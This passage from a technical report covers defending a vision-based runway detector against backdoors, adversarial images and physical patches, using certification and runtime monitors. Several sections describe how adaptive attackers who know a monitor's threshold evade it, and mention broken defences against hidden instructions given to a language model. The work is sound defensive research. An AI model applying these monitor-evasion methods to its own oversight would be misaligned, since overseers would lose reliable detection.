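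The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a multi-year programme on such checks. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes trigger inversion as arguably the programme's most successful approach, though it requires a lot of computation. Statistical analysis of the parameters was faster, but became much less effective on large, complex models. Researchers in the programme also found "natural" trojans, which are weaknesses that a model learns from its data without anybody planting them. For example, a runway detector might learn that a certain arrangement of approach lights always means a runway. An attacker could exploit that shortcut by placing a few lamps in a field, but trigger inversion could also find it.

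A wider test by Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, gives less reason for confidence. They reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that only about 58% considered an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence. Over 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, two datasets of very small images, and only about 20% used ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They then tested a range of defences, though not STRIP. On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift, which operates before training, cut the attacks' success to about 1% or less while keeping ordinary accuracy at roughly 66% to 80%. The other defences left the backdoor working or ruined the model. On a smaller dataset, however, Metasift stopped the hardest triggers only by reducing accuracy to below 10%.

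*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby, 2026) presents a check that needs neither the model's parameters nor any clean images, and reports attack success as low as 1.16%. That is the best result from Abdelnaby's own tests, so it needs independent confirmation.

If a check finds a backdoor, the safest response may be to discard the model. Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as unsolved, because defenders cannot be certain that nothing remains. The threat register assumes that further training on runway images doesn't remove a backdoor from borrowed weights, but this may understate the risk. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) surveys backdoors built into the structure of a network, such as an extra branch that stays inactive until a trigger appears. In one experiment it cites, researchers reset all the weights and retrained the network on clean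 ImageNet data. The structural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, while success for an ordinary backdoor fell below 2%. In a user study it also cites, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed the added part. The runway detector's developer should therefore borrow only the weights, and either write the network's structure itself or compare it piece by piece with a published design.

A clean result from all these checks is evidence against the kinds of trigger they look for. *Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of Machine Learning Based Systems* (Kawamoto, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) notes that some backdoors are hard to detect and recommends several layers of controls, such as pre-processing untrusted data even when no check has found a problem with it.

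### Adversarial training

Evasion needs no backdoor, so even a model trained on honest data is open to it. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it the right answer for each attacked image. Madry and colleagues gave the method its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Training looks for parameters θ that minimise the average, over the training images, of

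max L(f(x + δ), y), taken over all δ with |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every colour value j.

Here x is an image, y the correct answer, f the model with parameters θ, δ the attacker's change, ε the limit on the change to each colour value, and L a measure of error. With ε = 4/255, the attacker may raise or lower each pixel's red, green and blue values by at most 4 on a scale from 0 to 255, which a person would hardly notice.

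Nobody can calculate the maximum exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it. It works out how a small change in each colour value would affect the error, moves every value a little in the direction that increases the error, cuts back any change that exceeds ε, and repeats. This is usually called projected gradient descent (PGD). The program then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error on the attacked image.

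The evidence for hardening is a success rate under attack. RobustBench, a public ranking of hardened image models, measures this with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of the ranked models with ordinary ones. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) retested some of the ImageNet models on 1,000 images.

| Images | Limit ε | Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Source |
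|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Most robust in the ranking | 93.6% | 75.28% | Bunzel |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Most robust in the ranking | 78.80% | 62.12% | Bunzel |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Average of 30 hardened models | 73.12% | 46.69% | Bunzel |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | A ConvNeXt-S model with about 50 million parameters | 75.0% | 53.6% | *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* |

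The CIFAR-10 models date from 2024 or earlier. Even the best ImageNet model gets more than a third of the images wrong when an attacker makes changes that people barely see. These results show that adversarial training reduces the problem but does not solve it. A developer cannot apply the percentages to a landing aid, because sorting photographs into 1,000 classes is a different task from finding one runway.

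Hardening also reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel found that the 30 hardened ImageNet models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same design, and 17.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary model. If the runway detector lost 8.5 points, it would get about 153 more images wrong in every approach of 1,800 images, even without an attack. A safety engineer could reasonably refuse to accept that loss, and the case for accepting it depends on how likely an attack is according to the threat register.

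Most of the computation in hardening comes from the repeated attacks. Ordinary training runs each batch of images through the network once forwards and once backwards, and even the simplest attack doubles this, according to *SORA* (2026). Each further attack step adds another pass in both directions. In *Ignition Phase* (2025), one pass through the training data took 123.85 seconds with a 20-step attack, about 6.4 times as long as the 19.25 seconds without one. In *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), hardening one image model took about 10 hours on a single A100 processor, and a larger model took about six days on four. Researchers are looking for methods that need less computation. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) describes one that needs about as much as a three-step attack, with a comparison on handwritten digits.

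Measured accuracy under attack is always an upper limit, because a better attack may succeed where the tester's failed. In the test on 1,000 images, one model scored 48.4% against a long PGD attack and 42.4% against AutoAttack. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* also showed that attacks calculated with 32-bit numbers were significantly stronger than the same attacks with 16-bit numbers, so using 16-bit numbers to save memory can make a model look safer than it is.

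The limit ε suits an intruder with access to the image data, but it excludes most of what a person near a runway could do. A printed pattern changes a few pixels by a large amount, while these models learned to resist changes that are small at every pixel. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that adversarial fine-tuning made one family of models more robust to structural changes in images but not to colour changes. The developer should probably add simulated patterns and lamps to the training attacks, but success against them is evidence of robustness only to those patterns and lamps.

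### Formal verification

Testing with attacks cannot show whether an untried change would succeed. Formal verification can sometimes determine this for a given image. The engineer specifies every input the attacker could produce, such as all versions of one approach image in which no colour value differs from the original by more than ε. Software then calculates bounds on the rectangles the network could return for these inputs. If every rectangle within those bounds is within tolerance, the engineer has a robustness certificate for that image.

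The simplest method passes ranges through the network one layer at a time. For example, a neuron might compute a = 2x₁ − x₂, where both inputs are 0.5 and the attacker may change each by up to 0.1. Each input then lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so a lies between 2(0.4) − 0.6 = 0.2 and 2(0.6) − 0.4 = 0.8. If the requirement is that a stays positive, these bounds prove it without the need to try any attacks.

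The ranges can become much too wide. Suppose a second neuron b computes the same thing as a, and the output is a − b. The true output is always 0, but a program that tracks only the two ranges calculates a range of −0.6 to 0.6. These overestimates accumulate over many layers, until the program can no longer prove that a network is robust even if it is. Exact methods avoid this by examining separate cases. A common type of neuron passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, so the software must check both cases for each neuron whose input the attacker could switch between positive and negative. Thirty such neurons can produce about a billion combinations, and a large image model has far more than thirty, though good solvers rule out many cases early.

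Engineers can make verification easier by specifying a narrower set of inputs to check. Making a whole image brighter or darker by up to 10% involves one unknown number, whereas changing every pixel independently involves millions. The narrower set can also be closer to physical conditions such as a change in daylight, but it excludes images in which an attacker has brightened only one corner.

Each proof holds for one exact set of parameters, so the developer has to repeat all the proofs after compressing or updating the model. Some researchers also compute such bounds while the model is in operation.

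### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives certificates for networks that are too large for formal verification. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter established its standard guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The developer adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the model on each copy, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the image can alter this vote only slightly, because the noisy copies of the original and of the changed image overlap so much. The certified radius is

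R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each colour value, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). p is a lower bound on the probability that the model gives the winning answer for a noisy copy, and it must be above one half. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so a fraction p of a normal distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean. R is the largest total change for which the winning answer is certain to stay the same, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values, √(Σδⱼ²).

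With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, and R is about 0.58. Changing one colour value of one pixel from 0 to 1 is a change of 1, which exceeds this radius. A 10 by 10 patch has 300 values in three colours, and changing all of them from 0 to 1 gives a change of √300, or about 17.3, some 30 times the radius. To certify robustness to this patch with the same p, the developer would need noise with a standard deviation of about 7.4, more than seven times the range from black to full brightness, and no detector would find a runway in an image that noisy.

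The developer can only estimate p by sampling, so the number of model runs depends on how reliably p must be known. To show with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99, 688 noisy copies must all give the same answer. At 10 images a second, that is 6,880 model runs a second. Adding copies raises R slowly, to no more than about 0.95 even with 100,000 unanimous copies. The guarantee is statistical, with a one in 1,000 chance of overstating p, and it covers only the vote over noisy copies, not the original model running alone.

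Detectors output rectangles, which have no "most common answer", so they need a variation of the method. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang et al., 2020) takes the median position of each edge of the rectangle over the noisy copies. With σ = 0.25, a total change to the image of at most 0.25 cannot move the median beyond the 16th and 84th percentiles of the original positions. If those percentiles are at pixels 400 and 406 for the left edge of the runway, the median stays between them, and the engineer can convert that range into a sideways error for the landing aid.

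For an object near a runway, the certificate covers very little. If each camera pixel covers 0.03 degrees, a panel three metres square fills about 2 by 2 pixels from three kilometres away, or 12 colour values. A radius of 0.58 covers the panel if each value differs from the grass behind it by at most about 17% of the full range. From 300 metres, the same panel fills about 20 by 20 pixels, and the permitted difference falls to 1.7%. The certificate therefore covers a faint panel seen from far away, or slight interference with the image data, but not a clearly visible panel close to the aircraft. A panel that exceeds the radius might not fool the detector, but there is no proof that it won't.

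### Certificates designed for patches

Some certificates instead assume an attacker who can change the pixels inside one patch in any way but cannot change the rest of the image. This assumption fits the threat register better, because the register's requirement for objects near the runway refers to "stated sizes of pattern".

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a defense in which a model classifies an image many times, each time from one narrow vertical band, and the class with the most votes wins. An image 224 pixels wide has 224 possible bands if bands may wrap around the edge. When each band is 20 pixels wide, a patch 30 pixels wide touches at most 30 + 20 − 1 = 49 of them. At worst, the attacker moves 49 votes from the right answer to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by 98, so the patch cannot overturn a lead of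 more than 98 votes, whatever it looks like.

PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022, covers parts of the image with masks. Wherever a patch of the stated size appears, at least one mask hides it completely. Before release, engineers test a clean image with every single mask and every pair of masks (630 pairs for 36 masks). If the model gives the right answer every time, no patch of that size can change the final result on that image. In use, the program first applies one mask at a time. When the answers disagree, it adds each mask in turn to the images that gave a minority answer. The program rejects a wrong minority answer because at least one second mask hides the patch, and the model then gives the right answer. If the first mask already hid the patch, the model gives the right answer with every second mask.

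On ImageNet, the method reached 83.9% ordinary accuracy and guaranteed a correct answer on 62.1% of the test images against one square patch covering 2% of the picture. It reduces ordinary accuracy less than adversarial training does. But the other 37.9% of images have no guarantee, and an attacker can seek out such images, for example by waiting for an evening when haze makes the runway hard to see.

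Both methods give one answer for a whole image. ObjectSeeker, by Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2023), extends masking to object detectors and guarantees that a patch cannot make an object disappear. The certificate only requires the detector to return a box that overlaps the object. The landing aid needs a stronger guarantee, because a box could overlap the runway and still be displaced enough to guide the aircraft towards the grass.

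The size of the patch is also harder to choose for a landing aid than for a collection of photographs. In an image of 2,000 by 1,500 pixels from the same camera, 2% is a square about 245 pixels wide. That is large enough to cover a three-metre panel until the aircraft is about 23 metres away. But from three kilometres, a runway 45 metres wide and three kilometres long is about 29 pixels wide and 50 pixels high, so a mask of 245 pixels would hide all of it. The developer would have to use small masks far out and larger ones closer in, and prove the result separately for each distance. The certificate would still not cover a lamp that floods the lens, because it changes the whole image, or two panels placed far apart, if the proof assumes a single patch.

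## Detecting anomalies while the component runs

Some attacks, such as a lamp that floods the lens, will get past hardening. The developer can therefore add a runtime monitor, which observes the component as it runs and raises an alarm or triggers a response. For the runway detector, the threat register requires a monitor to warn the pilot within two seconds, or 20 images.

### What a monitor can check

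Monitors differ in what they measure, and for each of them there are attacks that leave the measurement normal.

| What the monitor checks | Example for the runway detector | An attack it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions lie inside the operational design domain | Distance, angle and visibility are within the specified limits | A printed pattern on a clear day |
| The input resembles the training data | The image is about as bright and detailed as the training images | A backdoor trigger that looks like an ordinary painted sign |
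| The model is likely to be right | The values inside the network resemble those from correct detections | An image designed to produce normal internal values as well |
| Outputs agree over time and across sensors | The rectangle moves as the aircraft's own motion predicts | An error that grows slowly |
| Queries look like normal use | Successive images form a plausible approach | Probing of a unit that the attacker keeps offline |
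| The software is unchanged | The hash of the parameters in memory matches the tested file | Anything placed in front of the camera |

Limits of the operational design domain are the easiest to check because engineers can write them as numbers. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, do this for a self-parking car. They start from a hazard, such as a failure to detect a pedestrian, trace its possible causes, and turn each cause into something a sensor can measure: light in lux, rain in centimetres per hour, fog as visibility in metres. They also use simulated drives to refine the limits automatically, but two of the refined rules in the paper contradict each other. In the same light, fog and sun angle, one rule puts a car at 60 km/h outside the domain, and another puts it inside if rainfall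 is at most 1.84 cm per hour. Someone has to resolve such conflicts before a monitor can enforce the limits.

A probing monitor examines the sequence of queries. In a real approach, the runway grows steadily from image to image, but someone probing the detector may send thousands of images that differ only in one patch. This monitoring suits a model that customers reach over the internet, where the developer sees every query. It helps little against an attacker who has bought a unit and controls its log.

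The software check is exact because a hash either matches or doesn't. Before each approach, the aircraft could also process a stored image with a known answer, which would expose some hardware faults that leave the file intact.

### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Two of the checks in the table are easy to confuse. An input is out-of-distribution if it differs from the training data, and out-of-model-scope if the model gets it wrong. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines the scope of a model f as the set of inputs x for which f(x) = Ω(x), where Ω(x) is the right answer. An ideal monitor would reject everything outside this set and nothing inside it. The scope depends on the model, so retraining changes it even if the training data stay the same.

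Guérin and colleagues illustrate the difference with CIFAR-10. Their network correctly classified 93.7% of the ordinary test pictures, and 80.4% when they doubled the brightness. A monitor that rejected all the brightened pictures as unusual would discard about four right answers for every wrong one. The network also made mistakes on pictures that were not unusual, including 127 of the 50,000 it had trained on.

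They then asked how much a perfect detector of unusual inputs would help. They could simulate one because they knew which images came from the ordinary test set. They tried it on two networks with 27 sets of unusual images. Some sets contained only objects from classes the network had never learned, so every answer about them was wrong. Even with those sets, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, because those errors were on ordinary images. It missed more when the unusual images were distorted pictures or adversarial attacks. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds for monitors, therefore judges a monitor only by whether it rejects wrong answers and accepts right ones.

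For the runway detector, light snow on the fields could be unusual but harmless. The runway might stand out as clearly as before, but a monitor fitted to green fields would raise an alarm. A small sign that triggers a backdoor would be harmful but look ordinary, since an airport is full of signs.

A monitor that uses the network's internal values may come closer to predicting errors. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, read EASA's guidance to mean that developers should monitor a model's inputs, its outputs and its internal representation of the situation, and describe the last as a critical gap. They trained a network to find the corners of a runway and broke its internal values down into 512 recurring patterns. Some patterns followed content, such as runway edges, and others style, such as haze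 or colour. Their monitor uses 34 of the patterns to check whether the network has found enough of the runway to be trusted.

The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96. AUROC is the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen bad input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The test used an artificial dataset derived from LARD's second version, so the result is weak evidence of how the monitor would perform on an attack.

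### The Mahalanobis distance

One widely used monitor measures how far the values an input produces inside a network are from those the training images produced. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) proposed it for image classifiers in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*.

Let φ(x) be the list of values, or features, that the network computes for image x just before its final output. To fit the monitor, engineers run the N training images through the finished network and calculate

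- the mean of the features for each class c, μ_c = (1/N_c) Σᵢ φ(xᵢ), taken over the N_c images of that class;
- one covariance matrix for all classes, S = (1/N) Σᵢ (φ(xᵢ) − μ)(φ(xᵢ) − μ)ᵀ, where μ is the mean of the class that image xᵢ belongs to.

The matrix S records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. For a new image, the monitor calculates the squared distance to the nearest class,

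M(x) = min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c),

and raises an alarm if M(x) exceeds a threshold T.

An example with two features shows what S does. Suppose each has a variance of 1, and they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. In one new image, both features are 1 above their means, and M is about 1.05. In another, one feature is 1 above its mean and the other is 1 below, and M is 20. Both points are the same straight-line distance from the mean, but the training images hardly ever produced the second combination of values.

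The runway detector recognises only one class, so in principle it needs one mean. But a runway three kilometres away probably produces very different features from one that fills the image, so the developer could divide the approach into distance bands and treat each band as a class. The fit needs many images, because with 384 features S has 73,920 different entries, and S⁻¹ does not exist unless there are more than 384 images. Guérin and colleagues also recommend fitting monitors only to images that the model gets right. With a different monitor, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% and barely affected precision.

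As with STRIP, engineers set the threshold so that only a small share of normal images exceed it, here using images that they kept out of the fit. Researchers usually set it to accept 95% of normal images, which is convenient for comparing methods but would give the runway detector 90 false alarms per approach. A threshold for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% is harder to set, because only one or two of 1,500 held-out images would exceed it, so its value would depend largely on which images happened to be held out.

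Engineers could calculate T instead if the features followed a normal distribution. In the example with two features, M would then exceed 13.8 for 0.1% of familiar images. But *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that the features of many image models are far from normally distributed. The length of the feature vector, ‖φ(x)‖, varied much more than a normal distribution would allow, and M largely followed this length. Images with a small ‖φ(x)‖ got small distances whether they were familiar or not.

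The monitor for a model called SwinV2-B wrongly accepted 58.2% of one collection of unfamiliar pictures, compared with 31.3% for another model that was slightly less accurate at its ordinary task. Black or single-colour images often went undetected because they cause little activity in the network. This weakness is worrying for a landing aid, since a lamp that floods the lens produces a nearly single-colour image.

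Müller and Hein address this by dividing φ(x) by its length, both when fitting the monitor and when using it. This improved detection consistently across 44 models. With the best model, the monitor still accepted 18.4% of the unfamiliar pictures at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

Lee and colleagues had already found that the basic distance is not enough on its own. They showed pictures of house numbers to a network trained on CIFAR-10 and set the threshold to accept 95% of normal images. The basic distance caught 54.5% of the house numbers. They raised this to 96.4% by combining distances from several layers of the network and shifting each image slightly towards its nearest class before measuring.

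They also tested the monitor on adversarial attacks. Against the DeepFool attack, its AUROC was 0.92 when they tuned it on DeepFool examples and 0.78 when they tuned it only on a simpler attack. The lower figure is more relevant to a developer who cannot know which attack will come. These attacks were not designed to evade the monitor.

### Three monitors on a runway detector

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, which supplied the operational design domain for runway detection, also tested three monitors on that task. The researchers trained a small detection network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway or drew a rectangle that did not closely match it. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the test images by this strict standard,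 without any attack.

The first monitor compared the aircraft's position and orientation with the limits of the design domain, such as a distance between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles. Another measured four properties of the image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and rejected images with extreme values. The model-scope monitor recorded the range of values that the last layer produced for correct detections in training, and rejected detections whose values fell outside that range. Percentages in the table are shares of all test images, except in the last column, which is calculated from the other columns.

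| Monitor | Errors rejected | Errors accepted | Correct images rejected | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| Design domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Resemblance to training data | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

The researchers emphasise that the monitors complement each other, since the three together caught nearly half of the errors. In an approach of 1,800 images, however, the combination would reject about 560 correct images and still accept 189 wrong ones. Among the images it accepted, the error rate was 17.7%, only slightly below the original 20.2%. If a monitor rejected images at random, about 20% of the rejected images would be errors, and the monitors for design domain and resemblance hardly did better. The researchers conclude that availability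 is still too low for safety-critical use.

The researchers then distorted the test images with brightness, blur, fog and noise. The aircraft's position data stayed the same, so the design-domain monitor could not detect the distortions. With mild noise, the network was still right on 68% of the images, but the resemblance monitor rejected almost all of them. With a medium "frosted" blur, the network's error rate nearly doubled to 38.6%, and the same monitor caught less than a sixth of the errors, apparently because the blur changed the four properties too little. With strong noise, the model-scope monitor caught only about 6% of the errors. The researchers suggest that distortions disrupt this monitor along with the network it depends on.

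The study included no attacks. It lists adversarial attacks among the causes of errors on familiar-looking inputs, and it relies on the model-scope monitor to detect those errors. On the undistorted images, this monitor caught only one error in five.

### Consistency over time and space

All three monitors in that study judge each image separately. A consistency check relies on real scenes obeying geometry and changing gradually.

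The aircraft moves about 6 metres between images, so from three kilometres away the runway's width grows by less than a tenth of a pixel each time. If the rectangle jumps 20 pixels to the left, or 0.6 degrees, the aircraft may have turned by that angle, which can happen in turbulence. Sideways movement can't explain the jump, because the aircraft would have to move about 31 metres in a tenth of a second. Gyroscopes measure the turn, so the software can subtract it and raise an alarm if a large jump remains.

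An attacker can avoid such jumps. If the rectangle drifts by a tenth of a pixel per image, it moves 60 pixels, or 1.8 degrees, in a minute, and no single step looks suspicious. A pattern that attracts the rectangle from the first image causes no jump.

If the detector finds the four corners of the runway, geometry provides a separate check. The corners give eight numbers (two coordinates each), and the camera's position and orientation have only six unknowns, which leaves two numbers to test whether the corners fit any possible view of the runway. If a printed pattern pulls one corner out of place, the corners usually won't fit. If all four shift sideways together, the check passes because they still fit the view from a camera that has turned slightly. A plain rectangle gives only four numbers, so the landing aid would have to take the aircraft's orientation from other sensors, leaving three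 unknowns and one spare number. The tolerance must also be tight, because Valentin and colleagues note that errors of more than two pixels can put the calculated position hundreds of metres out, mostly along the direction of flight.

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, trained a network to detect attacks by comparing images from several cameras at successive moments. They worked with end-to-end driving programs, which turn sensor data directly into steering, throttle and braking, in a driving simulator called CARLA. They simulated three attacks on the cameras:

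- Poltergeist uses sound waves to disturb a camera's image stabiliser, which blurs the picture.
- SNAL makes small changes to pixel values so that a detector reports objects that do not exist.
- ESIA uses electromagnetic interference to put coloured strips across the picture.

An attack that constantly blurred the images reduced the driving score of one program, Transfuser, from 100 to 0.13 on a 1,130-metre route. Blurring only every 11th image, or about twice a second, still reduced it to 36.

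The detector takes images from the left, centre and right cameras at two moments a twentieth of a second apart. It condenses each image into 64 numbers. One part of the network compares the three cameras, whose views overlap, and another compares the two moments. The last layer labels the current images as normal or as one of the three attacks. Sahu and colleagues trained the detector on 11,210 such samples from one route and tested it on 4,450 from another. Some samples paired an attacked moment with a clean one, so the detector could not treat every change as an attack.

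AD² labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly. A competing detector, CyberDet, reached 98.1% with about 20 times as many parameters. AD² took 0.16 milliseconds per decision on a graphics processor, which would be fast enough for 10 images a second.

The perfect score is limited evidence that the detector would work in operation. The detector trained on the same three attacks used in the test, so it may have learned what each attack looks like instead of learning to check consistency. Sahu and colleagues also assumed attackers who did not know about the detector, and they tested it only in simulation. The absence of false alarms among 1,780 normal samples proves little for a landing aid, because it is compatible with a true rate of about 0.17%, or three per approach. Even that estimate treats samples from a single route as independent, which favours the detector.

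Sahu and colleagues also tried methods that learn only what normal images look like. These detected the blurred images, but the features of the other two attacks overlapped with those of normal driving. A monitor that detects only unusual images would therefore have trouble with attacks already shown to be able to cause collisions.

Comparing cameras works best when the attacker interferes with the cameras or their data. A printed pattern beside a runway is a real object, so two cameras on the aircraft would both see it in the right place and growing at the right speed. Only the rectangle would be wrong. The comparison with satellite navigation, suggested earlier for the turned camera, could still expose that error.

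### How often an alarm means an attack

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per image would give a monitor an average of 1.8 false alarms per approach of 1,800 images. If the alarms were independent, about 83% of normal approaches would contain at least one, so a pilot who went around at every alarm would abandon most normal approaches.

Suppose the developer improves the monitor until it falsely flags only 0.1% of normal approaches. That is a far stricter requirement. With independent images, it would allow one false alarm in about 1.8 million images. Suppose also that one approach in a million is attacked and that the monitor catches 95% of attacked approaches. In a million approaches, there would be 0.95 correct alarms on average and about 1,000 false ones. By Bayes' rule,

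P(attack | alarm) = (0.95 × 10⁻⁶) / (0.95 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.001 × (1 − 10⁻⁶)) ≈ 0.00095,

so about one alarm in 1,050 is a real attack. Catching every attack would improve this only to about one in 1,000. To make half of the alarms real, the developer would have to reduce false alarms to about one in a million approaches.

The share of alarms that are right depends heavily on how common attacks are. If someone has been seen with a lamp near an airport, and one approach in 100 there is now under attack, about nine in ten of the same monitor's alarms are right. The calculation above counts any alarm without an attack as false, but such an alarm may still be useful, for instance when glare has pushed the rectangle onto the grass.

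Developers can measure the false-alarm rate because they can collect normal approaches, but the 95% is an assumption. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) points out that nobody has a representative collection of everything outside a component's intended scope, so tests can rank detectors but cannot give an absolute detection rate. It makes an exception for simple checks whose effect engineers can estimate. In its example, half of all out-of-scope uses of a driving component occur because the vehicle has left Germany. If the developer can detect 99% of these cases, that check alone catches 49.5% of all out-of-scope uses. Such an estimate is hard to make for attacks, because the attacker chooses which kind to use.

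Requiring several alarms in a row reduces false alarms, but by less than it would if images were independent, because false alarms, like the detector's own failures, tend to come in runs. With independent images, three consecutive false alarms would occur in only about one approach in 556,000. In the study of three monitors, images of the same runway were so similar that the researchers had to keep them all in either the training set or the validation set.

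Suppose that after one false alarm, the next image has a 90% chance of raising another. The average rate is still 0.1% per image, but false alarms now come in runs of ten on average. About 16% of approaches contain a false alarm and about 14% contain three in a row, so requiring three consecutive alarms removes less than a fifth of the false warnings. To bring false warnings down to 0.1% of approaches, the monitor would have to wait for about 50 consecutive alarms. That takes five seconds, in which the aircraft descends 15 metres, but the threat register allows only two seconds. Waiting for 20 consecutive alarms would take the full two seconds, and about 2.4% of normal approaches would still produce a warning.

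An average false-alarm rate can also hide the conditions that cause the alarms. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) argue in *CUBICS* that a single failure probability with independent trials is rarely adequate for machine learning, because performance depends strongly on the situation. They divide the operational design domain into situations, such as rain or no rain by day or by night, and estimate reliability separately for each. The same reasoning applies to false alarms. If 1% of approaches take place in low sun, 10% of the images in those approaches raise a false alarm, and the monitor raises none at other times, the average is 0.1%. Each low-sun approach would then have about 180 false alarms, and requiring three in a row would hardly help. *CUBICS* still assumes a roughly constant failure probability within each situation, so a developer who uses it for the runway detector should count whole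 approaches instead of single images.

Waiting for consecutive alarms can also let an attacker avoid detection by spacing out the altered images. Transfuser drove badly when only every 11th image was blurred, and such an attack would never cause two alarms in a row if the monitor reacted only to the blurred images. The monitor could instead count alarms within a window, for example two in any 20 images, but a short run of false alarms from glare would also meet that condition.

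## Attackers who know the detector

The 95% detection rate in the false-alarm calculation is for attackers who do nothing to avoid the monitor. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and chooses the attack accordingly. They may know what the monitor measures, its threshold and how many alarms it takes to warn the pilot. The threat register already assumes that somebody has this knowledge, because anyone who buys a unit can take it apart.

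Let s(x) be the monitor's score for image x and T its threshold. A tester who uses a fixed attack δ₀ measures how often s(x + δ₀) exceeds T. An adaptive attacker instead looks for the change δ that

does the most harm, subject to s(x + δ) ≤ T and to what he can physically produce.

If the monitor always catches δ₀, the attacker uses something else, and if it catches 99 of 100 known attacks, he uses the hundredth. A detection rate measured on fixed attacks is therefore an upper limit on the rate against the best attack, but the developer needs a lower limit. Testing more fixed attacks can reduce the upper limit but never establishes a lower limit.

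In the 2010s, researchers published many detectors for adversarial images, usually with high detection rates against existing attacks. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated ten of them with adaptive attacks, which are designed around a specific defence. In 2019, Carlini and others published guidelines recommending that researchers test every defence against an attacker who knows how it works. A year later, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences, even though the developers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks.

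### A margin that engineers can state in advance

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on the same data. It responds partly to work by Zhan and others, who broke eight published defences against instructions hidden in text, with attacks that succeeded more than 50% of the time against each.

In the engine maintenance system studied, a model reads sensor data from the last 30 operating cycles of a simulated jet engine and predicts how many cycles remain before it fails, up to 125. A language model then schedules maintenance. An attacker who can slightly alter the readings can make a healthy engine look worn out or a failing one look healthy.

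The fixed attack added the same small change to every window of readings and shifted the predictions by 65.3 cycles on average. For the adaptive attack, the researchers optimised the change again to keep it below each defence's threshold. The table gives the share of windows from healthy engines in which each attack caused an order for immediate maintenance.

| Defence | Normal windows sent to a human | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
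|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70.2% | – |
| Adversarial training | – | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Alarm when the model is too uncertain | 5.0% | 23.5% | 92.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.9% | 0% | 50.4% |
| Physics check | 2.7% | 0.6% | 4.6% |

The Mahalanobis detector, which here measured distances between sensor readings rather than between values inside a network, stopped every fixed attack and sent only 1.9% of normal windows to a human. A buyer who saw only those results would choose it. But an attacker who knew its threshold succeeded on 50.4% of the healthy windows, and could shift the prediction by a median of 54.1 cycles without raising an alarm. The threshold limits how unusual the readings look, which has no fixed relation to how far the prediction moves. The 50.4% is not an upper limit, because it counts only the successful attacks that the researchers' search found.

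The physics check relies on a fact about engines that no attacker can change. Remaining life never rises, and it falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use. The check stores the last 30 predictions it accepted and carries each one forward. If the model predicted fᵢ cycles jᵢ cycles ago, the engine should now have about fᵢ − jᵢ left. The median of these values is the anchor, A. The check raises an alarm if the new prediction f is below A by more than a tolerance τ, and a similar rule catches predictions that rise. An attacker who lowers the prediction by Δ therefore avoids this alarm only if

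Δ ≤ (f − A) + τ.

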